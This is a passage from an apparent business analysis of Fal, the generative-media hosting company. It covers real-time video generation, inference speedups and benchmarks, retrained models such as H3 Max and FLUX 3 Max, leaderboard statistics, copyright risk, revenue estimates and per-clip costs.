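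All the methods described so far deliver a finished clip. For live video, a model has to produce frames in order and show the first ones while it works on the rest. It generates a short chunk, stores the intermediate results, and uses them as context for the next chunk. It can't revise what the viewer has already seen.

If such a model is trained on real footage, it learns to continue from perfect frames, but in use it has to continue from its own slightly flawed ones, and the flaws build up. Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and four co-authors published in 2025, trains the model on its own output instead. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes the training loop. The model generates a chunk, stores its context, generates the next chunk from that context, and repeats this until the sequence is complete. Distribution matching then compares the whole sequence with a teacher model's. Storing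 every denoising step would take too much memory, so each round of training stops the denoising at a randomly chosen noise level.

Krea Realtime, a model with 14 billion parameters, was made with this method. It generates 11 frames a second in four steps on a single B200, according to an engineer who blogs as shauray8. That is fast enough to respond while someone types, but less than half the 24 frames a second of ordinary film. Drift also remains a problem. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) reports that colour shifts and blurring persist even when the training conditions match those in use, so imperfect training material can't be the only cause.

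Fal wants to serve this market. Taskaya told Sequoia in December 2025 that his team was working on streaming 24 frames a second and saw good demand. He didn't say how the models the team was speeding up generate their frames.

### How fast the open methods are

The most dramatic published speedup comes from *TurboDiffusion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a project of Tsinghua University, the video company Shengshu and the University of California, Berkeley. It combines distillation, sparse attention that skips 90% of the work, eight-bit numbers and custom kernels. On one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it cut the time to generate a five-second clip with Alibaba's Wan 2.1 from 4,767 seconds (79 minutes) to 24 seconds.

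Cutting the steps from 100 to three accounts for a factor of 33 in the headline speed-up of 100 to 200 times, leaving a factor of about six for everything else. (The 100 probably counts both guidance passes of a 50-step run, as in the example above.) The baseline was Wan's official code on a card with 32 GB of memory, which the model nearly fills at 16 bits. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the model fit comfortably in memory, and Zhang and colleagues mention smaller speed-ups on other chips, including the H100. Their version was three times as fast as FastVideo, which had already distilled the same model to three steps.

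Their timings leave out text encoding and decoding, and they support their quality claims only with example clips, not scores or a panel of viewers. They measured the speeds with three steps but recommend four for the best quality. The result is still impressive, but the threefold figure would be more useful to a company choosing a supplier.

vLLM's experiments are useful because they separate the methods. With the same H3 model and the same 49 passes, better code alone cut the wait from 82.2 to 56.9 seconds compared with Diffusers, a widely used open library. FastH3 then made a ten-second clip in 8.7 seconds, which is faster than the clip plays. vLLM declines to divide one figure by the other, since the prompts and software versions differed, and it has not yet shown that FastH3's clips are as good as the original's.

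| Test | Hardware | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Wan 2.1 14B, 5 s at 720p, against the official code | One RTX 5090 | 4,767 s | 24 s | 199× |
| The same model, against FastVideo | One RTX 5090 | 72.6 s | 24 s | 3× |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B, 5 s at 480p, against the official code | One RTX 5090 | 184 s | 1.9 s | 97× |
| vLLM: H3 with better code only, against Diffusers | Eight B300s | 82.2 s | 56.9 s | 1.4× |
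| FastH3, 10 s, sparse against full attention | Eight B300s | 9.8 s | 7.3 s | 1.35× |
| Fal: Ideogram V4, one image, all methods together | Blackwell chips | 2.75 s | 0.44 s | 6.3× |

The large speedups all come from changing the model and comparing it with untuned code. When both sides already use the obvious optimizations, the speedup is between 1x and 3x.

### Keeping a thousand models ready

Even a fast model responds slowly if it isn't loaded when the request arrives. Fal's original insight about serving came from its early days as a host for Python code. Customers were each renting chips to run their own copy of Stable Diffusion, and most of those chips sat idle much of the time. If ten customers each need a chip for a tenth of the day, at random times, they pay for ten chips when they rent separately, but a shared pool of three can meet their demand about 99% of the time.

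Real demand isn't random in this way, because many customers want a new model on the day it comes out. The mix of models they use also keeps changing. Taskaya told Sequoia that in mid-2025 a top-five model on Fal had a half-life of 30 days. The ten customers in the example all use the same model, whereas Fal offers more than 1,000, which can't all fit in chip memory at once.

Loading a model onto a chip that doesn't have it is called a cold start. The machine has to fetch the software, read the parameters and compile the kernels before it can handle requests. When Fal timed a cold start for Wan 2.1 on an H100 in August 2026, it took 275 seconds without measures to shorten it. Compiling the fast code and doing a first trial run took 203 of those seconds.

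To shorten startup, Fal has the first machine compile the kernels and save them to a shared disk, where later machines with the same type of chip can reuse them. Fal also uses FlashPack, a tool it has released as open source, to rearrange the parameters into one continuous file. The machine can then stream them from disk to GPU in overlapping pieces instead of unpacking them one at a time. Together these measures cut startup time to 96 seconds, and the time to read the parameters fell from 46 seconds to 7.7.

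A minute and a half is still a long wait for a clip that takes a few seconds to make. In the same tests, waiting for a free GPU sometimes brought the total to more than four minutes. Popular models therefore have to stay loaded, and the provider must decide how long to keep a rarely used one on an expensive chip in case of another request. Serverless customers choose this themselves, but Fal has to decide for the models in its own catalogue.

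To load models faster, Fal keeps copies of their parameters on the machine, elsewhere in the same data centre, and in central storage. According to Fal's documentation, a machine checks these places in that order, and each fetch leaves copies behind for the next machine. When a model goes unused for a while, the nearer copies may disappear, and the next user has to wait longer for it to load.

By December 2025 Fal had chips in about 35 data centres, up from 28 a month earlier by Taskaya's estimate. Fal takes capacity wherever it can find it, so the data centres belong to different suppliers and have different chips and networks. It therefore wrote its own software to treat them as one pool, and built its own network for delivering files. Yurtseven says Fal sends each request to chips that already have the model loaded, and keeps adjusting which chips run which models as traffic shifts.

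If a clip takes 20 seconds to make, an extra tenth of a second to reach a distant data centre makes no difference, so Fal can use chips almost anywhere. Live video at 24 frames a second needs a new frame every 42 milliseconds, and viewers notice a delay between typing and seeing the result. Fal then has to use nearby chips, which gives it fewer to choose from and probably leaves more of them idle. Its technical descriptions don't give the share of time its chips are busy, which would be a better guide to its costs than any kernel benchmark.

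### "Up to 10x faster"

Fal claims on its home page, *Generative AI*, that its inference engine "is up to 10x faster". The accompanying chart compares Fal with "alternative 1" and "alternative 2" on one image model, Flux dev, but doesn't identify the alternatives or give the hardware and settings. When Bessemer first invested, Goldberg and colleagues similarly claimed that the engine cut costs and latency by a factor of ten, and they gave no baseline either.

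Taskaya gave a more cautious estimate when Latent Space asked him whether models run ten times faster on Fal than they would if customers hosted them. He said the gain could be 1.5, three or five times, and ten "for certain models", but that promising ten for every model would be "a bit of an unfair thing to say". As an early example, he said Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from ten seconds to perhaps two on the same chip.

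That makes the advertised figure believable as a best case. According to Baseten, the example code that comes with a new image model usually has very few optimisations, so it is easy to run the model much faster than someone who uses that code unchanged. Distillation can add another large speedup. But Fal's best-documented case, Ideogram V4, reached a speedup of 6.3 times with every method combined, and that was measured against the full-precision model at its full number of steps, not against a competitor. Fal is very unlikely to be ten times faster than another specialist running the same model with the same number of steps. Its engine also cannot speed up models like Google's Veo 3, because Fal only passes those requests on to the maker.

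The quality part of the claim is harder to test. Fal reports "no visible quality loss" for Ideogram V4, based on its engineers looking at images. It also withholds details that outsiders would need to repeat the experiment, describing its distillation objective only as "custom" and the number of steps as "a handful", although it discloses enough for them to follow the general approach.

How long a lead lasts matters more to investors than its size. Taskaya told Sequoia that Fal could stay three to six months ahead at most, and that the latest PyTorch beat Fal's engine from a year earlier. Open rivals have moved quickly. LMSYS's *SGLang Diffusion* (2025), a free engine for image and video models, was released in November 2025 with speed-ups of 1.2 to 5.9 times. Two months later, LMSYS (2026) had made it up to 2.5 times faster again.

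In late August 2026, Fal launched H3 Max, its own tuned version of H3, which makes a five-second clip in under three seconds on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Within a week, vLLM published its results for FastH3, which took about 4.5 seconds to make a clip of the same length on eight B300s. Fal's version was still faster, and its announcement included human ratings, which FastH3 lacks. But Fal didn't say how many chips work on each clip, so outsiders can't tell which version is cheaper to run.

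Fal responds that there is always something the free software doesn't yet run well, because each new chip needs new kernels and researchers like to change the design of their models a little with every release. Yurtseven concedes that everyone else would catch up if new chips and new designs stopped coming.

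## Where the models come from and what Fal adds

A speed lead that lasts a few months can't by itself explain why customers stay with Fal. They also come for the catalogue, and other companies trained nearly all the models in it. Three of the four models featured most prominently on Fal's home page are H3, from the Shanghai company MiniMax; FLUX 3, from Black Forest Labs in Germany; and Seedance 2.5, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Fal made the fourth, H3 Max, by retraining H3, as part of a newer line of business in which it changes models as well as running them.

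### Open, licensed or passed through

H3's weights are open, so anyone, including Fal, can host and retrain the model. But some models with published weights have licences that restrict commercial use. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 dev in 2024 under a non-commercial licence, and a host that charges for such a model needs a separate agreement with its maker.

Other makers keep the weights private but give a copy to chosen hosts under contract. FLUX 3 seems to reach Fal this way. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) announced that the video model was available through the company's own API "and select partners", and a community post, Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, mentions plans to offer the image version through an API and as private weights. Fal must have had the video model's weights by October, because it trained the model further, and an API that only returns finished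 clips wouldn't allow that.

The remaining models, such as Google's Veo 3, run on their makers' own services, and Seedance probably does too. A promotional article, Barchart's *fal launches Seedance 2.0 API marking a major leap in AI infrastructure*, describes Fal's access as approved by ByteDance, unlike some other sellers' unofficial APIs. It doesn't specify whose chips run the model. But Seedance 2.5 takes more than four and a half minutes to make a ten-second clip in Fal's own speed tests, so Fal's engineers have probably never had the chance to tune it.

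How Fal gets a model also affects what it can charge. At the end of August, Fal sold H3 for 6 cents a second at 768p, while MiniMax's own price, as Artificial Analysis listed it in October, worked out at 8 cents. Fal's *Flux 3 Text to Video* lists FLUX 3 at 17 cents a second at 720p, and 凤凰网's *FLUX 3视频AI生成模型上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same price for Black Forest Labs. Fal can undercut a maker that has given its weights away, but a maker that controls them can presumably prevent this by contract or by charging Fal more.

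### Who pays whom

Stanciuc reports that Fal has started fine-tuning video models together with their makers, "sometimes in return for licensing fees or a share of revenue." Stanciuc doesn't say who pays whom, and Fal doesn't mention payment in its announcement of H3 Max. Read literally, the quote means that the makers pay Fal, but licensing fees normally go to a model's owner, which here is the maker.

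Who pays whom probably depends on who makes the sale. Customers who use FLUX 3 Max, Fal's retrained version of FLUX 3, on Fal's platform pay Fal. Black Forest Labs owns the underlying model and is unlikely to let Fal sell it for free, so Fal probably pays it something for these sales. If Black Forest Labs sold the same version through its own API, it would collect the payment and might owe Fal a share. One contract could cover both cases. For H3 Max, Fal may owe MiniMax nothing, depending on the terms of H3's licence.

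Fal's profit depends heavily on who makes the sale. In an invented example, a clip sells for $1.70 and the contract gives the other party 20%. If Fal sells the clip, it collects $1.70, hands over 34 cents and pays for the chips out of the rest. If the model's maker sells the clip and runs the model on its own chips, Fal collects 34 cents and has almost no costs. Fal's income from makers' sales is probably still small, because Fal uses far more computing power than it would need if most of its income came that way.

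### H3 Max and H3 Max Live

H3 Max, launched in late August 2026, is a version of H3 trained further on what Fal calls substantial new data, chosen to make the model follow prompts better and produce better-looking video. The engineers worked on the serving software at the same time and kept a shortcut only if the model did not fall in the rankings of Fal's quality tests.

H3 Max makes clips of 5 to 15 seconds with sound, at up to 768p. H3 also offers 2K and 4K, but Fal's *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* (2026) describes both as enlargements of a 768p clip. The name H3 Max suggests a premium version from MiniMax, but Morphic, a company that sells video tools, warns on its product page *Video generation* that the name is misleading. According to Morphic, only Fal hosts H3 Max, and MiniMax has never announced a model by that name. MiniMax did give Fal a statement for the launch, calling it "a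 natural partner".

Fal put H3 Max's throughput at roughly 35 times that of MiniMax's own H3 service. Design Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, said it was more than 50 times as fast. Multiples like these go out of date quickly. If Fal's figure refers to waiting time, it implies that MiniMax's service took about 105 seconds to make a five-second clip in August. In October, Fal's table listed 83 seconds for H3 to make a clip twice as long. Either MiniMax had sped up its service or Fal had timed H3 on a different one.

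The quality claims call for more caution. Fal had people compare clips from H3 Max with clips from twelve other models, including H3, Seedance 2.5 and Veo 3.1, and judge them on overall preference, prompt understanding and looks. H3 Max came first on all three and won most of its comparisons with each rival. But Fal had used the same kind of comparison to check successive versions throughout training, and it doesn't say whether the final test used new prompts. Reusing prompts would have given H3 Max an advantage.

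Outside rankings supported Fal at first. Its product page, *MiniMax H3 Max*, shows the model in first place for image-to-video (animating a still picture) on leaderboards from Design Arena and the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By late October, H3 Max was sixth on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, and H3 itself was first. The top three entries, including H3 at 768p, had all joined that leaderboard within the previous 30 days.

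By 31 August Fal had also released H3 Max Live. H3 Max generates video faster than it plays, but it delivers only finished clips, so it isn't suited to live video.

gen-ai.news' *Fal's H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026), which summarises a Latent Space post, reports that the Live model generates video faster than it plays and that the quality is decent but not the best available. The speed is easy to believe, since FastH3 reached it in vLLM's tests with the same base model. gen-ai.news gives no frame rate or delay, however, and infers from the name that the model is meant for streaming. It also doesn't say how long a stream stays stable, which would be the interesting number for a model whose selling point is video without end, because errors in this kind of generation build up. Fal wasn't alone in this market for long, if at all. In the same week a company called Visko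 launched Orbis, which makes 4K video in real time and accepts new prompts while the stream is running.

### FLUX 3 Max and its scores

On 19 October Fal announced FLUX 3 Max, developed with Black Forest Labs. As with H3 Max, Fal trained an existing model further and made it faster. This time the base model was private, so Fal needed its maker's cooperation.

EconoTimes' *fal Lists Different FLUX 3 Max Generation Times in Launch Materials* (2026) reports that Fal's product page gives an average of 12.45 seconds to generate a ten-second clip, while its announcement gives 10.95. The product page lists 277.80 seconds for Seedance 2.5, so FLUX 3 Max is about 22 or 25 times as fast, depending on which figure is used. At either speed, it generates video slightly slower than playback, unlike H3 Max.

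Fal did all the timing, which matters more than the gap between its two figures. The wait for a Seedance clip depends on the model and on ByteDance's chips, including how many it assigns to each clip and how busy they are. The comparison with the original FLUX 3 is a better measure of Fal's work. That model took 126.44 seconds, so Fal made it about ten times faster, though this too may partly reflect different hardware.

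| Model | Time for a 10-second clip, by Fal's tests | Image-to-video Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 83.26 s | 1,140 | 1,124 to 1,156 |
| FLUX 3 Max | 12.45 s (or 10.95 s) | 1,138 | 1,123 to 1,153 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 277.80 s | 1,138 | 1,121 to 1,155 |
| H3 Max | About 3 s for a 5-second clip | 1,125 | 1,108 to 1,142 |
| FLUX 3 | 126.44 s | 1,086 | 1,070 to 1,102 |

The quality scores come from Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in either model. Its evaluators see two clips made from the same picture, without knowing which models made them, and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a statistical model (called Bradley-Terry) then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes at once. The scores use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the expected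 share of votes for A is:

**1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

Only differences between scores are meaningful. The leaderboard fixes one version of the Chinese video model Kling 3.0 at 1,000, so FLUX 3 Max, at 1,138, should win about 69% of comparisons with it. H3 leads FLUX 3 Max by two points, so it should win 50.3% of comparisons between them.

FLUX 3 Max's score is based on 5,054 samples, with a 95% interval of 1,123 to 1,153. The interval shows how far the score might be off because evaluators saw these clips and not others. Halving its width would take about four times as many votes. Artificial Analysis says the intervals may be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats every vote as independent, even though one person casts many of them.

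Together, the two uncertainties mean that H3 could be anywhere from 24 points ahead of FLUX 3 Max to 20 points behind it. FLUX 3 Max would therefore win between 47% and 53% of votes against H3. This doesn't show which model is better, but it rules out a large difference, which is useful to know when one of them is much faster. Because of this uncertainty, Artificial Analysis gives FLUX 3 Max a possible rank of first to sixth. It placed fourth on the separate text-to-video board.

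Two scores can differ meaningfully even when their intervals overlap. If each score is uncertain by 16 points, the intervals overlap until the scores are 32 points apart. But a gap of about 23 is already unlikely to be chance, because both scores would have to be wrong in opposite directions.

FLUX 3 Max's lead over FLUX 3 passes this test easily. It is 52 points, give or take about 22, so evaluators should prefer Fal's version 54% to 61% of the time. FLUX 3 Max ran at 720p, while FLUX 3, judging by the price on the board, ran at 1080p. H3 Max trails its own base model, H3, by 15 points. That gap could be chance, but the votes make it very unlikely that most people prefer H3 Max, as Fal claims. Fal apparently made FLUX 3 both faster and better, and H3 much faster at about the same quality. Both are real achievements, and the faster H3 is still very useful to someone waiting for a clip.

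Makers' own tests tend to show better results for their models than independent tests do. Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX 3 tied with Seedance 2.0 in image-to-video, but on the October board it was 35 points behind. The top rankings also change quickly. On a rival board run by Arena (2026), Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led on 1 December, followed by Kling 4.0 and H3, with FLUX 3 twelfth. Neither of Fal's versions was in the top twelve, perhaps because Arena hadn't tested them.

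Separate names help Fal on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis can label a host's altered copy of a model "Modified", for example because of distillation, and hide it from the default view. Its October leaderboard lists H3 Max and FLUX 3 Max as separate models.

### What the suppliers could do

All this work starts from a model that somebody else paid to train. Black Forest Labs is a partner that can also compete with Fal, because both sell speed, an API and help with custom models. On 3 December, six weeks after FLUX 3 Max, Black Forest Labs launched an image model that makes or edits a picture in three seconds. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) calls the model the fastest frontier image model in the world. The company offers it through its own API. Businesses can also license FLUX weights, fine-tune them with help from the company's engineers and run them on their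 own machines.

A supplier could hurt Fal just by giving it new models late. FLUX 3 opened to a limited group on 23 July, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026), and the video model went on general sale on 4 August. Fal has to be among the "select partners" for each limited release. Models on Fal lose popularity quickly, so a host that got a popular one a month late would miss much of the period when demand is highest.

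Makers can also supply Fal's competitors, and a maker that publishes its weights makes its model available to all of them. Pika H3 Flex, released in October, appears from its name to be another descendant of H3. It scores 1,124 in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, against 1,159 for H3, and the intervals don't overlap. Retraining an open model therefore doesn't guarantee a better one, and Fal's skill has some value. But if Black Forest Labs publishes FLUX 3's weights, as it reportedly plans to, other hosts can try to build their own FLUX 3 Max.

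Fal's best protection is that it has many suppliers. The top twelve models on Arena's December board come from nine companies, and customers don't want nine contracts. Small labs also benefit from Fal's large developer base and its chips, since they might struggle to meet demand for a hit model alone. Google and ByteDance have their own clouds and need Fal much less. Six of the nine companies are Chinese, and either the US or the Chinese government could restrict the trade.

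The "omni" models that once worried Fal's investors are also getting closer. FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio in a single system. If a few such models replaced dozens of specialised ones, the companies making them would have more power over Fal. Exclusive versions like H3 Max give Fal something to bargain with. Fal could go further and train a base model from scratch, but that would be expensive and put it in direct competition with the companies it depends on.

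### Copyright

Hollywood studios have so far targeted the companies that make the models. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California over Hailuo, a video service it had advertised as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". They accused MiniMax of using their work without permission and of letting subscribers generate clips of characters such as Darth Vader. In February 2026, after ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0, Disney and Paramount sent it cease-and-desist letters, and the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, protested publicly. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

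No studio appears to have sued Fal. The 2025 complaint named MiniMax and related companies, not the businesses that host its models. But Fal sells both model families that the studios object to, and it names Hailuo in the site description that search engines can display.

Under American law, a studio could argue that Fal itself makes the infringing copy, because Fal's chips generate the clip and its servers store it. Fal would answer that the customer chose the prompt and Fal's machines only processed the request. That defence seems stronger when Fal passes the request to ByteDance than when Fal runs the model itself.

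A studio could also try to hold Fal responsible for what its customers do. The Supreme Court made this harder in March 2026, when it ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers infringe. The provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Vicarious liability is a separate rule for companies that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. It fits Fal better than an internet provider, because Fal charges for each clip and could block prompts that name famous characters.

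Post-training exposes Fal to a legal risk that a company that only hosts models doesn't have. Fal chose the new data for H3 Max and didn't disclose in its announcement where the data came from. If the data included films or shows used without permission, a studio could sue Fal over the training as well as the clips the model generates. American courts haven't settled when such training is legal.

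Statutory damages for wilful copyright infringement go up to $150,000 per work, so a case over 1,000 works could in theory cost $150 million, more than a tenth of what Fal raised in October. A company that licenses its model can promise to cover a host's legal costs, but open weights usually come with no such promise. Fal's contracts with its suppliers are private, so outsiders don't know who would pay.

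## What Fal earns and what computing costs it

Fal doesn't publish accounts. Outsiders know its revenue only from remarks by the founders, estimates by Sacra, and press reports that rely on unnamed sources. Nearly all of these figures are annualised, which means they are sales from a short recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. A company that sold $10 million in October has annualised revenue of $120 million, whatever it sold in the other eleven months.

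### From $2 million to $800 million

Taskaya told Latent Space that Stable Diffusion XL brought in Fal's first million dollars. He said revenue then went from about $2 million to $10 million within a month of Black Forest Labs releasing FLUX, a family of image models, in August 2024. He must mean annualised revenue, because $10 million in a single month would be far above any estimate for that year.

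Fal passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue a year later. Yurtseven announced it in an interview ten days before the end of August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Fal raises $125M Series C and crosses $100M ARR* (2025). First Round Capital also says Fal grew from $2 million to more than $100 million in under two years.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $25 million | Estimate by Sacra |
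| July 2025 | $95 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| August 2025 | Over $100 million | Yurtseven, in TBPN Digest |
| End of 2025 | About $285 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| February 2026 | $400 million | Estimate by Sacra |
| March 2026 | About $400 million | The Information, at second hand in Rojas |
| Some time before November 2026 | $800 million | One unnamed person, in Bloomberg's report |

The early figures agree. Sacra gave $95 million and a growth rate of 4,650% in a year, which implies about $2 million in mid-2024, the same starting point as Taskaya's account. The two $400 million figures may be a single estimate that one publication repeated from another.

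The $800 million figure matters most for the October round but has the least evidence behind it. It comes from one person familiar with the matter, and Stanciuc dates it only to "earlier this year".

Estimates of Fal's growth depend on the missing month. Sacra estimates that revenue grew about 18% a month in January and February. If it had doubled to $800 million by the end of June, growth had continued at roughly that rate, and Fal may have been selling a good deal more by October. If it didn't double until the end of October, growth had slowed to about 9% a month. Some time in the summer seems more likely, because "earlier this year" would be an odd way to describe the previous week.

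### Why $800 million isn't a year's sales

Annualised revenue of $800 million means sales of about $67 million a month. When a company grows this fast, its sales over a calendar year are much lower than its annualised revenue at the end of that year. If revenue rose smoothly between Sacra's estimates, Fal sold a little over $100 million in 2025, although it ended the year at an annualised $285 million. If annualised revenue reached $800 million between the end of June and the end of October 2026 and then stopped growing, sales for 2026 would be between $575 million and $650 million. Any further growth would raise that total.

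The founders use the term ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue and comes from subscription software. A firm that sells yearly subscriptions knows that most of this month's customers will still be paying next month. But most of Fal's revenue depends on use, and a customer can stop sending requests at any time. Some large customers commit to a volume in advance, according to Sacra, but the share of revenue these contracts cover isn't public.

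Fal's annualised sales went from $2 million just before FLUX's release to $10 million a month later, so a single month can be a misleading guide to a year's revenue. Revenue could fall in the same way if a popular model left the platform, though that doesn't seem to have happened so far. Gur said in September 2025 that each new model brings a jump in traffic that adds to the existing business, according to TBPN Digest's *Fal co-founder on generative media demand surge* (2025). His example was Nano Banana, Google's image editor, which people used to keep characters and objects consistent across clips. They then made more video, so it didn't take customers away from video models.

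Some of the spending is very concentrated. Yurtseven told Sequoia Capital that he had seen one person run up a $500,000 bill. He said that changing one thing in a long chain of models and running everything again can cost $1,000. This revenue is valuable to Fal, but it may not last, and it probably depends on a fairly small number of enthusiasts and studios. More reassuringly, Gur said that Fal's startup customers, companies with fewer than 200 employees, had combined revenue in the billions of dollars. People were evidently paying for these companies' finished products, not just trying demos.

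### How much Fal keeps

The $800 million may also include money that Fal passes on to model makers. Suppose a customer pays Fal $1 for a clip from somebody else's model and Fal owes the maker 80 cents. Fal can count the whole dollar as revenue and treat the 80 cents as a cost, or it can count only the 20 cents it keeps. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue is five times larger in the first case.

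Under American accounting rules, a company counts the full price of a service as revenue if it controls the service before the customer gets it. Fal clearly has that control when it runs a model on chips it rents, so it would count the full price and record any licence fee as a cost. The answer is less clear when it forwards a request to Google's Veo 3. Taskaya says a reseller can have a dedicated pool of Veo capacity, with its own speed guarantees. If Fal pays for such a pool whether or not customers use it, it bears a risk that an agent wouldn't, which is an argument for counting the full price. Annualised figures given to reporters don't have to follow these rules.

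As an invented example, suppose 40% of Fal's $800 million comes from models it only resells, and it passes on 80% of that money. It would then keep $544 million before paying for any chips. The true share from resold models could be much smaller, but they have mattered to Fal's growth. Taskaya names Veo 3 as one of the biggest jumps in the company's history. Video also grew from 18% of revenue in February 2025 to more than half by September, when some of the best-known video models were closed.

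Fal's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, would answer much of this question. Those costs are mainly chips and payments to model makers. No figure for the margin is public, and Sacra estimates only Fal's revenue.

Fal co-founder Yurtseven said that the company makes more money on cheap models that customers use in bulk than on the most advanced ones, according to TBPN Digest. He could have meant total sales or profit, but profit would make sense. He told Sequoia Capital that customers usually combine an expensive, top-quality model with a cheaper "workhorse". His examples of expensive models were Veo, Kling and Sora, whose owners control access to them. Fal can't cut the cost of a clip that Google makes with Veo, but it can cut the cost of running an open model. Yurtseven told Latent Space that being the first to speed up a new model helps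 margins until others catch up.

### What a ten-second clip sells for

FLUX 3 Max has a list price of 17 cents a second, or $1.70 for a ten-second clip. Fal sold it at a 75% discount until 7 November, which brought the clip down to 42.5 cents.

Black Forest Labs' own prices for the original model, as 凤凰网 reported them in August, depend on quality and on what the customer starts from:

| Black Forest Labs' price for FLUX 3 | From text or an image, 10 s | From another video, 10 s |
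|---|---|---|
| Draft | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| HD | $1.70 | $4.10 |
| Full HD | $2.90 | $5.30 |

Fal's list price therefore matches the HD price of the much slower original, so customers pay nothing extra for the speed. During the discount, a finished clip from FLUX 3 Max cost less than a draft from Black Forest Labs. Black Forest Labs describes a draft as a quick preview that the model can later render at full quality with the same subjects and motion.

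Low prices per clip matter because professionals throw most clips away. Yurtseven describes creators who generate hundreds, pick one and build a story around it. A creator who keeps one clip in ten needs to generate 60 for a minute of usable video, which costs $102 at the list price or $25.50 at the discounted price.

### What it costs to make

The cost of the chips for one clip is:

**(number of GPUs × seconds × hourly price per GPU) ÷ (3,600 × share of time the chips are busy)**

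The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and the share of busy time accounts for the idle chips Fal also pays for. If a chip is busy half the time, Fal pays for twice the computing time each clip uses.

Only the time is public for FLUX 3 Max (12.45 seconds, the slower of Fal's two figures), so the other inputs here are assumptions. Eight GPUs is a reasonable guess, since large GPU machines commonly hold eight and vLLM used eight in its tests of H3. The assumed price is $5 an hour, about twice the lowest H100 rate on Fal's October price list, because a model this fast probably runs on newer chips. The last assumption is that the GPUs are busy half the time.

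Running eight GPUs for 12.45 seconds uses 99.6 GPU-seconds, which cost 13.8 cents at $5 per GPU-hour. Dividing by one half raises the cost to 27.7 cents. If Black Forest Labs gets 30% of the sale, also an assumption, Fal pays it 51 cents at the list price of $1.70 and keeps 91 cents after computing costs. At the discounted price, the fee falls to 12.75 cents and Fal keeps 2 cents.

| GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Busy | Chip cost | Left at $1.70, after a 30% fee | Left at $0.425, after a 30% fee |
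|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.49 | 80% | $0.01 | $1.18 | $0.29 |
| 8 | $2.49 | 50% | $0.14 | $1.05 | $0.16 |
| 8 | $5.00 | 50% | $0.28 | $0.91 | $0.02 |
| 8 | $5.00 | 25% | $0.55 | $0.64 | −$0.26 |
| 16 | $5.00 | 25% | $1.11 | $0.08 | −$0.81 |

The results range from an excellent business to a poor one, and the published facts fit all of them. At the list price, Fal's gross margin on the clip would be 69% in the top row and 5% in the bottom row. (These figures leave out smaller costs such as storage and payment processing.)

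In the middle row, the licence fee is nearly twice the cost of the GPUs. If these guesses are roughly right, Fal's profit on FLUX 3 Max at list price depends more on its contract with Black Forest Labs than on what it pays for GPUs. At the discounted price, the GPU cost matters more than the contract. With eight GPUs at $5 an hour, Fal breaks even at list price if the GPUs are busy 12% of the time, but at the discounted price they have to be busy 46% of the time.

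The original FLUX 3 takes 126.44 seconds a clip, but it may cost less than ten times as much to run as the retrained version. On the same eight chips, each clip would cost $2.81, more than its price, so the original probably runs on fewer. On a single chip at $5 an hour, again busy half the time, it would cost 35 cents a clip. The retrained version on eight chips would then be ten times as fast but only 21% cheaper to run. If both versions use the same number of chips, the retrained one is 90% cheaper. Fal hasn't disclosed which of these cases is closer to the truth.

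H3 allows a partial check, because vLLM published the number of chips used for FastH3. Generating a ten-second clip takes 8.7 seconds on eight B300s, which costs 19 cents at the same $5 per chip-hour and 50% utilization. Fal was selling ten seconds of the original H3 for 60 cents in August, so a version as fast as FastH3 could earn a healthy margin at that price, at least if MiniMax charges no fee. But B300s may well cost more than $5 an hour, and at $10 the computing for each clip would cost 39 cents.

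### How busy the chips are

The share of time Fal's chips are busy is the hardest input to guess. Its customers are mostly in the United States and Europe, and traffic drops when it is night in both. According to TBPN Digest, in September 2025 Fal was keeping its chips overnight because it might not get them back in the morning, and it would rather pay for idle chips than turn customers away. Fal saw moving capacity around the world over the course of the day as an idea for later.

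As a hypothetical example, if the chips are 80% busy for 16 hours a day and 30% busy for the other eight, they average 63%. Fal can raise that average by finding work that can wait until night. It now retrains models itself, which can be done at any hour, so training may fill some of the idle time. But Fal can't push the average close to 100% without making customers wait at the busiest times.

A chip shortage also raises this figure, because the chips are nearly always busy and each clip costs less to make. Fal's margins may therefore have looked unusually good in the summer of 2026, when the shortage was hardest on its customers. The margins should fall when Fal adds chips ahead of demand.

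### The summer shortage

Gur's published account of the summer of 2026 covers little beyond the rate limits. Rojas links the surge in demand to customers who rely on open models and reports that it forced Fal to acquire more computing power. There is no public information on how long the limits lasted, which customers they affected or how many requests went unserved.

Turning away requests probably cost Fal only a modest amount directly. With revenue of $67 million a month, it would lose about $7 million by turning away a tenth of all requests for a month. The greater danger is that customers leave and don't come back, since those who use an open model such as H3 can find another host for it.

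The shortage also makes the revenue figures harder to interpret. If Fal couldn't serve everyone, its chip supply limited its sales in those months, and demand was higher. An investor could reasonably see that as a good sign, because more chips would immediately bring in more revenue. But demand can look higher than it is during a shortage, because customers who can't get enough computing capacity from one provider may send the same work to several.

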